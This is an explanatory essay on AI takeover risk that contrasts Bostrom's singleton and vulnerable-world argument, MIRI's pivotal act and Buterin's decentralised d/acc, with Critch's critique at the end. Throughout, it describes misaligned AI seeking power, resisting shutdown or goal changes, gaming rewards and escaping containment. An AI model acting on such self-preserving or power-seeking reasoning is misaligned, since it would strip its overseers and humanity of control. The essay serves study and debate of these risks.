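# Accepting the risk of AI takeover while rejecting a singleton or a pivotal act

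## Two commitments that seem to conflict

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems permanently seize control of the world from humanity. Takeover risk is the chance that AI systems with goals their makers did not intend will do this. Most of the worry concerns superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task.

Some of the people who did most to spread concern about AI takeover also supplied drastic remedies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at its highest level. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, put forward the pivotal act, one deliberate action that ends the danger from everyone else's AI projects. Others accept the risk but reject both ideas. The fullest example is Vitalik Buterin,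 the founder of Ethereum, a blockchain network with no central operator.

Buterin stated both halves of his position in his long essay *My techno-optimism* (November 2023). He writes that a superintelligent AI that turned against humanity "may well leave no survivors". Islands of civilisation would remain to rebuild after the worst cases of climate change, nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, but even Mars might not be safe from such an AI. He also objects that too many plans to prevent such disasters involve "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power" and hoping for the best. A recent example was OpenAI's five-member board, which had tried that month to fire its chief executive, Sam Altman, and refused to explain why.

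The two commitments are in tension. If one hostile AI can kill everyone, there seems to be a strong case for an institution that can stop every such AI, but that institution would have more power than any government has ever had.

### How a takeover could happen

An AI is misaligned when its goals differ from those its makers or users meant it to have. Small cases are common. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) describes an agent whose trainers rewarded it for reducing the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes. It learned to put a bucket over its head, because the reward was a poor measure of what the trainers wanted. In another case, the problem appeared when the agent's surroundings changed. The agent had learned to open chests with keys, but it had also learned to pursue the keys themselves, so where keys were plentiful it kept collecting them and left the chests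 shut.

The argument that odd behaviour could lead to takeover relies on instrumental convergence. Bostrom stated this thesis in 2012. It holds that some intermediate goals are useful for so many final goals that a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) gives the usual examples. An agent can achieve nothing once it is switched off, so almost any agent has a reason to stay on. It also has a reason to stop people from rewriting its goals, because an AI that wants paperclips can expect fewer of them if its owners make it want something else. Resources and information are useful for nearly everything. Most of these goals are forms of power. Buterin argues more briefly that a superintelligence would want to consume resources and secure its own safety, that the Earth is full of resources, and that humans are a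 predictable threat.

Tarsney adds two claims that the case needs. First, developers will find it hard to be confident, before they deploy an agent, that they have trained out its tendency to seek power; high intelligence does not by itself produce good goals. Second, an agent with superhuman abilities that values power would endanger everyone, most simply because it would probably get that power.

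Philosophers dispute the central step. Thorstad separates three claims that writers often conflate: that power would help most agents reach their goals, that many agents will therefore pursue it, and that many will pursue it so far that humanity will permanently lose control if they succeed. The takeover argument needs the third and strongest claim, and Thorstad finds no good argument for it. He notes that money would help with many of his own projects, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He adds that language models grasp ordinary moral limits quite well. When he asked GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer fast, it refused to consider giving everybody tumours for research. This is weak evidence because, as Thorstad grants, a system with bad goals would have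 a reason to hide them.

Tarsney uses decision theory to examine the same step. His agent maximises expected utility as it moves through a tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of a finite set of outcomes. To represent ignorance of what the agent wants, he draws its utility function at random from a distribution that favours no outcome over another. Roughly, a goal is convergent if such an agent would be more likely than not to pursue it. Power is convergent on several definitions, but no such measure of power ranks every pair of options. If one branch leads to a choice between outcomes A and B, and another to a choice between C and D, an observer who does not know the agent's goals cannot predict which branch it will take.

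The prediction is firmer for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Whatever an agent wants, it can do at least as well when it can bring about any outcome as when it has fewer options. Instrumental convergence is therefore more informative about superintelligence, which is the case at issue, than about the assistants and agents people use today.

Evidence from real systems is suggestive but thin. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. It judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a grade that describes the strength and direction of the evidence and is not a probability. Six of the eight properties received the same grade.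 Autonomous replication was graded speculative, and the evidence on situational awareness (roughly, a model's knowledge of what it is and what situation it is in) leaned against plausibility. The most common flaw was artificial test conditions, which may not reflect behaviour in real use. The studies also cover only models released by mid-2025, and much more capable ones have since replaced them.

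A takeover might also be impossible to undo. Uuk and colleagues concentrate on power-seeking systems because people can more easily recover from a system that is merely unpredictable than from one that resists correction. In *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning, four speakers hold that a vastly more intelligent entity could model and exploit people so well that nobody could control it, negotiate with it or contest its position. Buterin compares a superintelligence with human owners to an adult who is the legal slave of an eight-year-old child. He thinks it clear that the adult, given enough time to talk, could persuade the child to sign a paper granting freedom, and he sees no reason why the superintelligence would do worse. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes in its summary of the International AI Safety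 Report 2026 that regaining control could be expensive or even impossible, but that some experts find the scenario implausible.

Much also depends on the speed of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence. In a slow takeoff, governments and rival developers would have time to notice a dangerous system and counter it with AIs nearly as strong. In a fast one, the leading system could get too far ahead to catch before anyone responded. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Buterin described the worst case as a "step function", in which whoever first makes a great leap, such as nanotechnology or a hundredfold gain in computing power, uses it to find all the other improvements before anyone else and then takes over everything.

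### The argument for a single authority

These ideas combine into a short argument for concentrated power:

1. A misaligned superintelligence could take over permanently.
2. One such system anywhere is enough.
3. Unless prevented, someone will eventually build one.
4. Only an authority without rivals can prevent it.

If all four premises hold, humanity can be safe from takeover only under an authority without rivals.

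Premise 1 is easy to accept because it is only the claim that takeover is possible. Premise 2 matters more to the argument. Societies can live with some crime and pollution because a single failure does not end the society, but if premise 2 is true, they have no such margin with AI takeover. Thorstad's doubts are mainly about premise 3. A reader who shares them can agree that somebody will build a superintelligence and still doubt that it will be the kind that seeks control of the world. This doubt is less reassuring if many projects build one. If each project had an independent 1 per cent chance of producing such a system, the chance that at least one of a hundred projects did so would be 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63 per cent. Premise 4 depends on the idea that an authority with rivals cannot enforce a ban on them, and that any rival may be tempted to go ahead.

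The argument leaves open whether the authority needed to prevent a takeover would itself be a comparable disaster, so a person could accept every premise and still reject that authority.

Buterin accepts premise 1 with some reservations. He calls the extinction story a speculative hypothesis, but one that has survived more than a decade of scrutiny, and he cites a 2022 survey in which machine learning researchers gave it an average probability of 5 to 10 per cent. Late in the essay, he writes that someone will eventually create a superintelligence unless the world creates a government able to "detect and stop every small group of people hacking on individual GPUs" (the chips that run AI models). This implies that only a world government could prevent superintelligence for good, which is very nearly premises 3 and 4 together, except that he is speaking of any superintelligence and the premises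 concern a misaligned one. He is also close to accepting premise 2 for human beings as they now are, since he says that no combination of people "using tools with their hands" could hold its own against a superintelligence.

He concludes that people must join themselves much more closely to computers so that they are no longer the slower side, but he does not call for the world government. He also does not hold to premise 4 consistently. Elsewhere in the essay he wonders whether agreements to ban the most advanced AI research outright might be more popular than schemes that leave it to a few licensed developers. Such an agreement would have to work without a world ruler, at least for a while.

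Pluralist replies, which seek safety without giving any single actor unchallengeable power, can be classified by the premise they deny. Supporters of a balance of power, which Buterin calls "polytheistic AI", deny premise 2 because they expect a rogue system to face many others about as strong as itself. Supporters of defensive technology also deny premise 2, arguing that secure computers and good protection against pandemics would leave a hostile AI far fewer ways to do harm. Those who favour restraint by agreement deny premise 4 because they think rival states can jointly prevent what none could prevent alone. Human enhancement is harder to classify, because its advocates can concede that a superintelligence would defeat people as they are today and propose to make people more capable.

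### Buterin's position before 2023

Buterin had held both views for years. In a 2016 essay, *Why Cryptoeconomics and X-Risk Researchers Should Listen to Each Other More*, he argued that the two groups were working on the same problem. AI safety researchers want to control a machine much cleverer than themselves, while blockchain designers want fixed and simple rules to govern clever, self-interested people. The main lesson he drew from blockchains was decentralisation, in which separate teams build overlapping parts of a system so that one team's mistake does not affect the whole. When Robert Wiblin asked him about the parallel in an interview published as *Vitalik Buterin on effective altruism, better ways to fund public goods* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), he called the AI problem harder because events could move faster and be more difficult to stop. He said the risk of a superintelligence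 that kills everyone in pursuit of some other goal was "plausible enough to be concerned about".

He had already donated money to address that concern. Late in MIRI's 2017 fundraiser, he gave Ether (Ethereum's currency) worth $763,970, the largest donation of the fundraiser (MIRI, 2018). On 12 May 2021, he gave another 1,050 Ether, worth $4,378,159, according to MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021).

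A much larger gift went that year to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from technology. The institute's *Finances* page describes the donation as "large and unconditional" and Buterin as by far its largest donor, with no role in its decisions, but doesn't give the amount. InfluenceWatch, a secondary source, puts the amount at $665.8 million in cryptocurrency. One result was a $25 million grants programme on existential risk. Gilgallon (2021) announced the programme in *FLI June 2021 Newsletter* and credited it to Buterin and the community around the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu.

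By 2022 Buterin was defending the worry in public. That June, while a paper called "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" was circulating, one of his Twitter followers suggested that a third world war was the bigger danger. Slashdot's *Are Unfriendly AI the Biggest Risk to Humanity?* (2022) reproduces his reply that such a war might kill one or two billion people, but a bad AI "could truly kill off humanity for good". Later that month he tweeted that he wanted the world to be more like dath ilan, a fictional parallel Earth invented by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, as Locke (2022) reported in *Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin bashes ultrawealthy for buying ‘wasteful zero sum crap’*. The ties were still close in 2023, when *My techno-optimism* opened with thanks for feedback to Nate Soares of MIRI and Jaan Tallinn, a board member of the Future of Life Institute.

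Buterin's resistance to a central authority is just as old, and is clearest in what he told Wiblin about biotechnology. If engineered pathogens became cheap enough to make, he said, the only stable arrangements would be a totalitarian world government that inspected every advanced supply chain, or people no longer living in cities. This is the four-premise argument applied to a virus instead of an AI, and Buterin immediately chose the second option, because he preferred making an attack less deadly to giving someone the power to forbid it. He had calculated that people spread evenly over the Earth's land would number about 51 per square kilometre, and that at this density a nuclear bomb would be a less cost-efficient way to kill them than a band of hired samurai.

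In 2023 he named that preference d/acc, where the "d" stands for defensive but also for decentralised, democratic or differential. The programme aims to speed up technologies that protect people without relying on a central power, ahead of technologies that make attack easier. He presents it as a more selective branch of effective accelerationism (e/acc), whose followers want faster technological progress in general. He also describes it as a version of the effective altruists' "differential technology development" that gives more weight to liberal and democratic values.

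## The singleton and the case for it

The authority without rivals in premise 4 would be a singleton. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, borrowed the word from set theory, where it means a set with only one member. He uses it for a world order with a single agency at the top. That agency could prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and effectively control the main features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

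The agency can take many forms. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a friendly superintelligent machine, if nothing else were strong enough to threaten the machine or thwart its plans. Bostrom even allows for a singleton without a ruler. A moral code might tell its followers to treat one another better than they treat outsiders. Once enough people follow the code, and can tell well enough who is complying, outsiders do better by joining, even if they care nothing for its content. Such a code would be a singleton if it spread to everyone and were detailed enough to coordinate behaviour across the whole world.

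A singleton need not be oppressive. It could contain as much variety as a liberal democracy, and if it were a superintelligent machine, it might enforce a few background conditions, such as security, while people hardly knew it was there. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, in which everyone would gain if all held back but each has a reason not to.

A misaligned AI that had taken over the world would also be a singleton. People who propose a singleton to prevent AI takeover are therefore hoping that a good one will arrive before a bad one.

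### What counts as a singleton

A hegemon is a state much stronger than any other. It wins most disputes, but it cannot always stop a rival from growing, and it does not set other countries' taxes or borders. A world government is one type of singleton, although it would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth. A treaty body has only the powers its members grant it, usually in one field, and members can normally leave. A treaty that nobody could break or leave would be close to a singleton.

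A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world if it chooses. Such a lead can produce a singleton, which is a settled order rather than a position in a contest. According to Bostrom, an agency with a decisive lead in AI or molecular nanotechnology could use it to stop everyone else from catching up.

The United Nations Security Council can impose binding sanctions and authorise the use of force, but it has neither of a singleton's two powers. Any of its five permanent members can veto its decisions, and it has no army of its own and cannot tax anyone. Bostrom counts the UN and its predecessor, the League of Nations, as the most ambitious attempts so far at limited forms of world government.

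The Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which countries phased out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, solved a global coordination problem. Bostrom cites it as a success in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). The protocol worked a little like the self-enforcing code, since its members restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out. But it covers only one group of chemicals, so it is not a singleton. The world can evidently solve some global problems without a singleton, so the case for one must rest on harder problems.

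A more difficult case is a company whose AI could disable every rival project and every army, but which leaves them alone. It has a decisive strategic advantage. Whether it is a singleton is less clear, because Bostrom defines a singleton by what it is able to do. One test is whether the company would stop a rival that began to catch up. If it would, it is already the highest authority, however rarely it acts. If it would let the rival draw level, its supremacy is temporary and governments still run the world. Bostrom remarks in a footnote that global governance of a "weak or latent" kind presumably already exists where one actor has such overwhelming power. A pluralist has to object to this company even if it behaves perfectly, because nobody could challenge it if it began to behave badly.

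### The singleton hypothesis

The singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom calls this an open question but thinks the hypothesis "more likely true than not". One of his reasons is that political organisation has grown in scale, from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, with regional alliances and multinational organisations added since. If this trend continues, it ends in a single unit. This is weak evidence, because political units also break up. The UN began with 51 members and now has 193, largely because empires dissolved.

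His other reasons are better. Surveillance, including reliable lie detection, would make a central authority easier to maintain, and a breakthrough in AI could give one agency a decisive lead. Demand for a singleton might also grow if people believed that nothing else could solve their worst coordination problems. A catastrophe could speed this up, as the two world wars did when they led to the League of Nations and the UN. Once formed, a singleton might last forever if its security technology let it suppress every internal challenge.

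Bostrom also names two forces that could work against a singleton. Wider use of cryptography may make it harder to form one that relies on strong central control, and "enlightened resistance" may make one less likely if a singleton's costs and risks exceed its benefits. Buterin is an example of both, since Ethereum runs on cryptography and he opposes concentrated power.

The benefits Bostrom lists are all solutions to coordination problems. A good singleton could end dangerous arms races. It could prevent a scramble to colonise space that would burn up the resources there, which a model by the economist Robin Hanson predicts will otherwise happen. It could also stop evolutionary pressures from pushing humanity towards a dystopia. Finally, it could prevent a state or clique that gains a decisive technological advantage, such as superintelligence, from using it to harm or rob everyone else.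 Bostrom grants that such a group might form its own singleton, but argues that one created beforehand could have shared the benefits more fairly.

The main danger is that the singleton turns out to be bad. States go bad too, but other states limit the damage. They may overtake a country that stagnates, or invade it. Some of its people may emigrate, and foreign technology and the example of more successful societies may encourage reform. A bad singleton has no neighbours to correct it in these ways. A good one might reduce the danger by deliberately preserving different societies within itself. Bostrom also lists as drawbacks extra bureaucracy and the risk of war if someone tried to create a singleton by force while others could still resist. He adds that trying to prevent a singleton could also be dangerous.

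### A world that needs policing

The argument so far shows that a singleton could be useful, but not that humanity needs one to survive. Bostrom came closer to showing that in 2019. He compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, or beneficial, and others have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks only luck has kept them from drawing a black one.

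Bostrom illustrates this with nuclear weapons. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. He then imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Secrecy would fail, because other physicists would soon rediscover the method. No government could confiscate all the glass, metal and batteries. In the version he calls optimistic, many cities are destroyed, and the survivors live under constant surveillance and can be executed on the spot for owning the wrong materials.

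The vulnerable world hypothesis generalises from this example. It holds that if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade, or something equally bad. Bostrom set the threshold below extinction because he wanted to know how bad the danger must be to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies.

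The semi-anarchic default condition is the present world order, and it has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, particularly where states' vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many are largely self-interested, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

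He then sorts vulnerabilities by how the devastation would come about.

| Type | Source of the devastation | Bostrom's example | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | A few people with destructive motives, once mass destruction becomes easy | "Easy nukes": bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Preventive policing in every country |
| Type-2a | Powerful actors, usually states, with strong incentives to do enormous harm | "Safe first strike": whichever side launches its missiles first escapes retaliation | Global governance |
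| Type-2b | A great many people, each with an incentive to do slight damage | "Worse global warming": temperatures rise by 15 or 20 °C instead of about 3 °C | Global governance, sometimes with more policing |
| Type-0 | A hidden risk that nobody expected | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment converts the planet into strange matter | More caution, provided that less careful actors do not rush ahead |

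Bostrom arrives at policing and governance by ruling out the alternatives. Stopping all technological development would itself be a catastrophe. Slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones, the strategy that Buterin's d/acc descends from, can buy time but does not solve cases where attack permanently keeps the advantage over defense.

Changing people's motives would not help much against Type-1 threats either. Bostrom suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. A new weapon might let an ordinary person kill a million people, a billion, or everyone, and Bostrom treats these possibilities as about equally likely. The number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation could therefore be anything from one to several hundred or more. Halving the number of willing attackers prevents the devastation only if the number needed falls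 between the old total and the new one.

That leaves policing and governance, and some threats require both. If one malicious use of a biological technology could kill billions, every country would have to monitor its citizens closely enough to prevent it. A single state that refused, perhaps because its constitution protected privacy, would endanger all the others, so somebody would have to be able to compel it. (Buterin would rather "armor the sheep", meaning make attacks do less harm.) Bostrom doubts that states would achieve such monitoring and enforcement by ordinary negotiation. During the Cold War all sides accepted that a nuclear war could destroy them, but the arsenals grew to about 70,000 warheads, and decades of effort achieved only limited disarmament.

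Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what extreme policing might look like. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that point in all directions. AI software interprets the recordings in real time and passes anything suspicious to human "freedom officers", who can speak to the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. He says he meant the names to sound Orwellian. Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to about US$140 per person per year, a hypothetical figure he chose to illustrate the scale, the system could watch the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. He thinks it would probably pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime.

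Bostrom's argument is conditional on the hypothesis, whose truth he regards as an open question, although he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. If the hypothesis is true, that is a reason for more surveillance and stronger global governance, and the strength of that reason depends on how probable the hypothesis is. He does not say whether it outweighs the reasons against these measures. Among those reasons, despots could become safe from rebellion, and a world government could come under the control of people with a bad ideology and never allow anyone to try an alternative.

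He doubts, however, that people could wait until a black ball appeared before building the system. A surveillance network would take years to construct, and the warning might come only hours or days ahead. The capacity might therefore have to exist in advance, on standby, and he admits that this creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism". One safeguard would be to design the system so that no one could use it without the consent of several independent parties.

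The hypothesis also supports something less than a full singleton. The authority must be able to suppress acts that nearly everyone condemns and settle disputes that would otherwise end in devastation. It need not control taxes or territory, but it also need not be legitimate. Bostrom says that, as far as this argument goes, one superpower would be enough if it could impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency.

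### Where superintelligence fits

Bostrom classifies the race to build superintelligence as a Type-2a vulnerability. A leading developer may have to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and losing its lead to someone willing to take greater risks. Like the states in "safe first strike", each developer has an incentive to do something that endangers everyone. The classification fits well as long as only a few companies and states can afford to build the strongest systems.

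If the cost fell far enough, the problem would begin to look like Type-1, the world of small groups with individual GPUs that worries Buterin. It would be worse than "easy nukes" in one respect, because someone could build a misaligned superintelligence in the mistaken belief that it was safe, whereas blowing up a city takes intent. Bostrom discusses this kind of error as the "unilateralist's curse". When many people with the same aims judge a risk separately, and any one of them can act alone, somebody will probably go ahead even if doing so is very unwise. This could happen without an apocalyptic residual, and screening people for destructive motives would not help.

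Type-0 also fits, and it is a problem for the argument for a singleton. Bostrom reserves this type for disasters caused by bad luck rather than a failure to coordinate. The people responsible would have gone ahead even with perfect coordination, because they thought the benefits outweighed the risks. For example, a world government could ban every other AI project, removing the pressure to hurry, and its engineers could still build a misaligned superintelligence by mistake.

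The comparison is weakest once an AI is running, because in all of Bostrom's main examples only people have plans. Preventive policing works by catching people while they prepare, so it can stop someone from building a dangerous AI but is much less useful against one that is already running and may be cleverer than the police. His remedy for "safe first strike" is to forbid states from using the weapons, and he suggests that a global institution might keep some bombs in case anyone cheated. Unlike a bomb, a misaligned superintelligence kept in reserve might try to get out. The Panopticon would also be vulnerable, because it would rely on AI software to examine the recordings. A hostile AI that gained control of that software could use it to watch everyone on Earth.

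### Bostrom's later views

Bostrom's recent papers do not call for a world authority over AI. This is consistent with his 2019 argument, which was conditional, but his emphasis has changed.

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that one or more companies should develop artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with human-level abilities across most fields). Investors worldwide, including rival governments, could buy shares, and the host government would regulate the work. Bostrom argues that people who own part of a project have less reason to race against or sabotage it. He also thinks the model is fairer than an American state project, which would exclude 95.8 per cent of the world's population. He estimates that the state project would have a Gini coefficient of about 0.96 even if every American had an equal stake, where 0 is perfect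 equality and 1 is the most unequal distribution possible. He estimates the coefficient for world share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92, which is still extremely unequal.

He takes no side on whether there should be one company or several. If AGI resembles other technologies, competition is useful. If the main danger is a misaligned superintelligence, the leading company may need time to pause and add safeguards, and it has less time if competitors are close behind. In that case, the host government could license a single company and press other countries to ban its competitors.

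Even this arrangement would contain some checks on power. To deter the host government from seizing the company, a group of countries could each hold a cryptographic key, and the data centres would run only while enough of them kept sending signed messages. Two-thirds of the countries together could halt the project, but no single country could. A worldwide monopoly on AGI would require a binding agreement among all the states able to build it, and Bostrom very much doubts that the political will exists. In a preamble to the paper, he describes the model as "basically the status quo" and says he does not hold it with great conviction.

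The following year he turned to timing. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares launching a superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, since everyone now alive will die without some great advance in medicine. His simplest model gives people an average of 40 more years without superintelligence. If the launch succeeds, they get 1,400, on the assumption that new treatments keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everybody immediately, it raises life expectancy when

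(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97 per cent.

A second model lets people wait while research makes the launch safer. Delay costs lives, because people go on dying of ordinary causes, but it also reduces the risk. Let *m*<sub>0</sub> and *m*<sub>1</sub> be the annual death rates before and after a successful launch, *p*<sub>0</sub> the initial risk of catastrophe, and *r* the continuous rate at which that risk declines. The best delay is

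*t*\* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*<sub>0</sub>(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. With Bostrom's death rates, and a risk that falls by a tenth each year, an initial risk of 50 per cent justifies waiting about nine years. An initial risk of 20 per cent justifies only about eight months.

More elaborate versions assume that safety research will speed up once researchers have a finished system to study. They often recommend a pause of months or a few years at that point. Bostrom sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

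These results are based only on the interests of people now alive. In a preamble to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he had also planned to ask which timing would minimise existential risk, but set the question aside. The omission matters because someone chiefly concerned with humanity's survival would put far more weight on future generations. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. His criticism fits the first half of Bostrom's slogan better than the second, and Bostrom denies that his analysis by itself supports any particular policy.

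Bostrom most favours the least centralised kind of pause, in which the leading developer spends its lead on extra precautions. This needs no new enforcement body and ends when a competitor catches up, but the lead may be only a few months. A government moratorium could last too long or push the work into the military. An international ban might avoid that shift to the military, but he warns that strict enforcement could eventually lead to a global totalitarian system, while lax enforcement would leave development to secret programmes and the least cooperative states. He sees more promise in a limited agreement in which the United States and China would suspend large training runs for a fixed period and perhaps let inspectors check that their biggest AI centres were idle.

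He also raises a danger that was not on his 2005 list. When the launch date arrives, the people in charge may prefer to wait a little longer, and they may feel the same on every later date. In a world with several developers, competition would probably end the delay. But a single dominant actor, or an international body with wide discretion over timing, could postpone the launch indefinitely.

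## The pivotal act and the objections to it

A singleton is dangerous mainly because it lasts. MIRI's remedy, the pivotal act, looks more modest than a singleton because it is a single action that stops everyone else's dangerous AI projects. In principle, the people who carry it out need not govern anyone afterwards.

Yudkowsky's own definition, given in the *Pivotal act* entry of Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, is broader. It covers any action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. The term once covered catastrophes too, but by late 2021 researchers were using it only for good events.

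The definition is deliberately strict because researchers are tempted to call any useful work pivotal if it might help indirectly. Yudkowsky compares AI development to dealing from a deck in which a few aces represent superintelligences. A red ace is a good outcome, a black ace is a disaster, and the dealing continues until one turns up. Changing the aces from 10 to 90 per cent red would be pivotal. Slowing the deal by 1 per cent would not be, nor would raising the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 per cent, although he would welcome that increase.

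One of Yudkowsky's examples of a pivotal act is an AI that uploads 50 human researchers and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed, so that they could do a century of alignment work in less than four days. Making people much more intelligent would also count, as would preventing any hostile superintelligence from arising. Curing cancer or proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, would not. Yudkowsky considers a world government that monitors dangerous technologies a borderline case, presumably because it would give people more time to build a safe AI without making them better at building one.

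### Why one project would have to stop the rest

Yudkowsky (2022) argues in *AGI Ruin* that humanity needs a pivotal act. Because GPUs are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, he expects weaker and weaker organisations to become able to build an AI that could destroy the world, with five more reaching that point within two years of the first. He argues that if the leading developers all held back, they would only delay this, unless hardware and software progress stopped completely worldwide.

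The leader cannot solve this by building something harmless. Yudkowsky remarks that a sponge is very safe, but building one does not stop Facebook AI Research (Meta's AI laboratory) from destroying the world six months later. The leader therefore has to use its AGI to stop the others while few others have one. In a 2021 conversation with the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky said this window would last between three months and two years in the best case.

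His stock example is to destroy every GPU in the world with self-replicating nanomachines. He calls this a "mild overestimate" of the power a pivotal act requires, and he does not recommend it, because machines that had to find chips in such a complicated environment would be needlessly hard to align. He told Ngo that he had a different act in mind but did not name it. He said it would be easier to align but was also outside the Overton window, the range of policies that people treat as politically acceptable. Using the GPU example lets him discuss the scale of the task while assuring anyone who is outraged that he does not plan to do it. It also makes his proposal hard to assess, since nobody can check whether the unnamed act is any safer.

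Limiting the AI to a bounded task is supposed to make alignment manageable. Nobody knows how to give a superintelligence goals good enough for running the world, but a team might be able to align a system for one job. MIRI (2017) described the sequence it thought most likely to end well. A well-run project with a large lead would build a "minimal aligned AGI", with only the abilities needed for a few scientific and engineering tasks. The resulting technology would end the acute risk period, in which AGI threatens human survival. A stable period would follow, giving people time to think about the long-term future. MIRI wanted this time because it expected irreversible decisions made in a hurry to be catastrophic. It did not intend to build the system itself, and it thought no existing project met its conditions, which included tight security, trustworthy leadership and a detailed understanding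 of how the AI worked.

Yudkowsky argues that there are no weak pivotal acts. Stopping every other AI project takes a great deal of power, and an AI with that much power is dangerous even if its makers want it for only one bounded task. An AI that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones. Likewise, an AI that can design nanomachines to hunt for chips could design them to hunt for people, so its makers must align it well enough that it never does. Yudkowsky sets a low standard for success. He would accept a system that did the job with a less than 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people.

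Ngo suggested a gentler act, using AGI to make progress on alignment faster than humans can. Yudkowsky replied that this would be more dangerous than engineering nanomachines, because the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. Ngo also thought an AI could become far better than people at proving theorems without having goals in the outside world. Yudkowsky did not rule out such a system and said he would be extremely interested in a pivotal act that needed only theorems, but he did not know of one.

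### An event that has to last

A pivotal act, unlike a singleton, does not by definition involve lasting control. But whoever carries it out can safely give up control afterwards only if the danger the act removed does not return.

Melting every GPU would leave the chip designs and the engineers, so the danger would return once factories had replaced the chips. If researchers needed 30 years to solve alignment and each round of destruction delayed the danger by three, the group would have to destroy the chips ten times. Governments would soon have to treat it as the authority on who may own a computer. The group could instead leave the nanomachines in place to destroy new chips as they appeared. Whoever controlled the machines could then stop any rival, which is one of the two powers that define a singleton. The group could take the other power, control over matters such as taxes and territory,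 whenever it chose.

Some acts might avoid this. If uploaded researchers solved alignment in a few days, other projects could be suppressed only briefly, as Yudkowsky hopes, although somebody would still have to make sure every developer used the solution. Enhancing human intelligence would leave power spread out if enough people were enhanced. Mayer (2023) complains in *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are* that many people confuse a pivotal act with using AGI to take over the world, and he proposes one without a "monolithic control structure".

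The acts least likely to create a singleton are those that change what people know or can do, because an act that works by prohibition needs somebody to maintain the prohibition. MIRI's 2017 outline left open who would maintain the stable period.

### Critch's case against acting alone

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, had met at least a dozen people who seriously believed that the first laboratory with a safe AGI should shut down all the others by force. Critch (2022), in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, broke their argument into three steps:

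1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it very carefully.
2. If the first group to build a safe AGI allows other projects to continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI eventually.
3. The first group should therefore use its AGI to destroy the other groups' hardware.

Critch accepts step 1, and he accepts step 2 if "the group allows" is changed to "the world allows". He rejects step 3 because a company with an AGI does not have to do everything itself. Before reaching AGI, the company will probably develop other abilities that surprise people. It can demonstrate these to influential outsiders who had not believed in the danger, and those outsiders can help bring in regulation.

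He also thinks that planning such an act does harm long before anyone can carry it out. The laboratory must hire people who can tolerate hostility towards the rest of the world, and these people will find it hard to cooperate with other institutions. As the staff grows, colleagues with ordinary opinions will begin to look like possible defectors. If the team obtains a powerful AI, its members will feel pressure to use it before competitors can shut the project down or defend themselves.

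People who leave the company will carry news of the plan to other companies. Those companies will fear for their property and even their employees' safety, since an attack on their hardware could go wrong and injure people. They will race harder and take more risks.

These are predictions about how organisations behave, and Critch had no example to test them on. He was relieved that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not appear to be planning a pivotal act.

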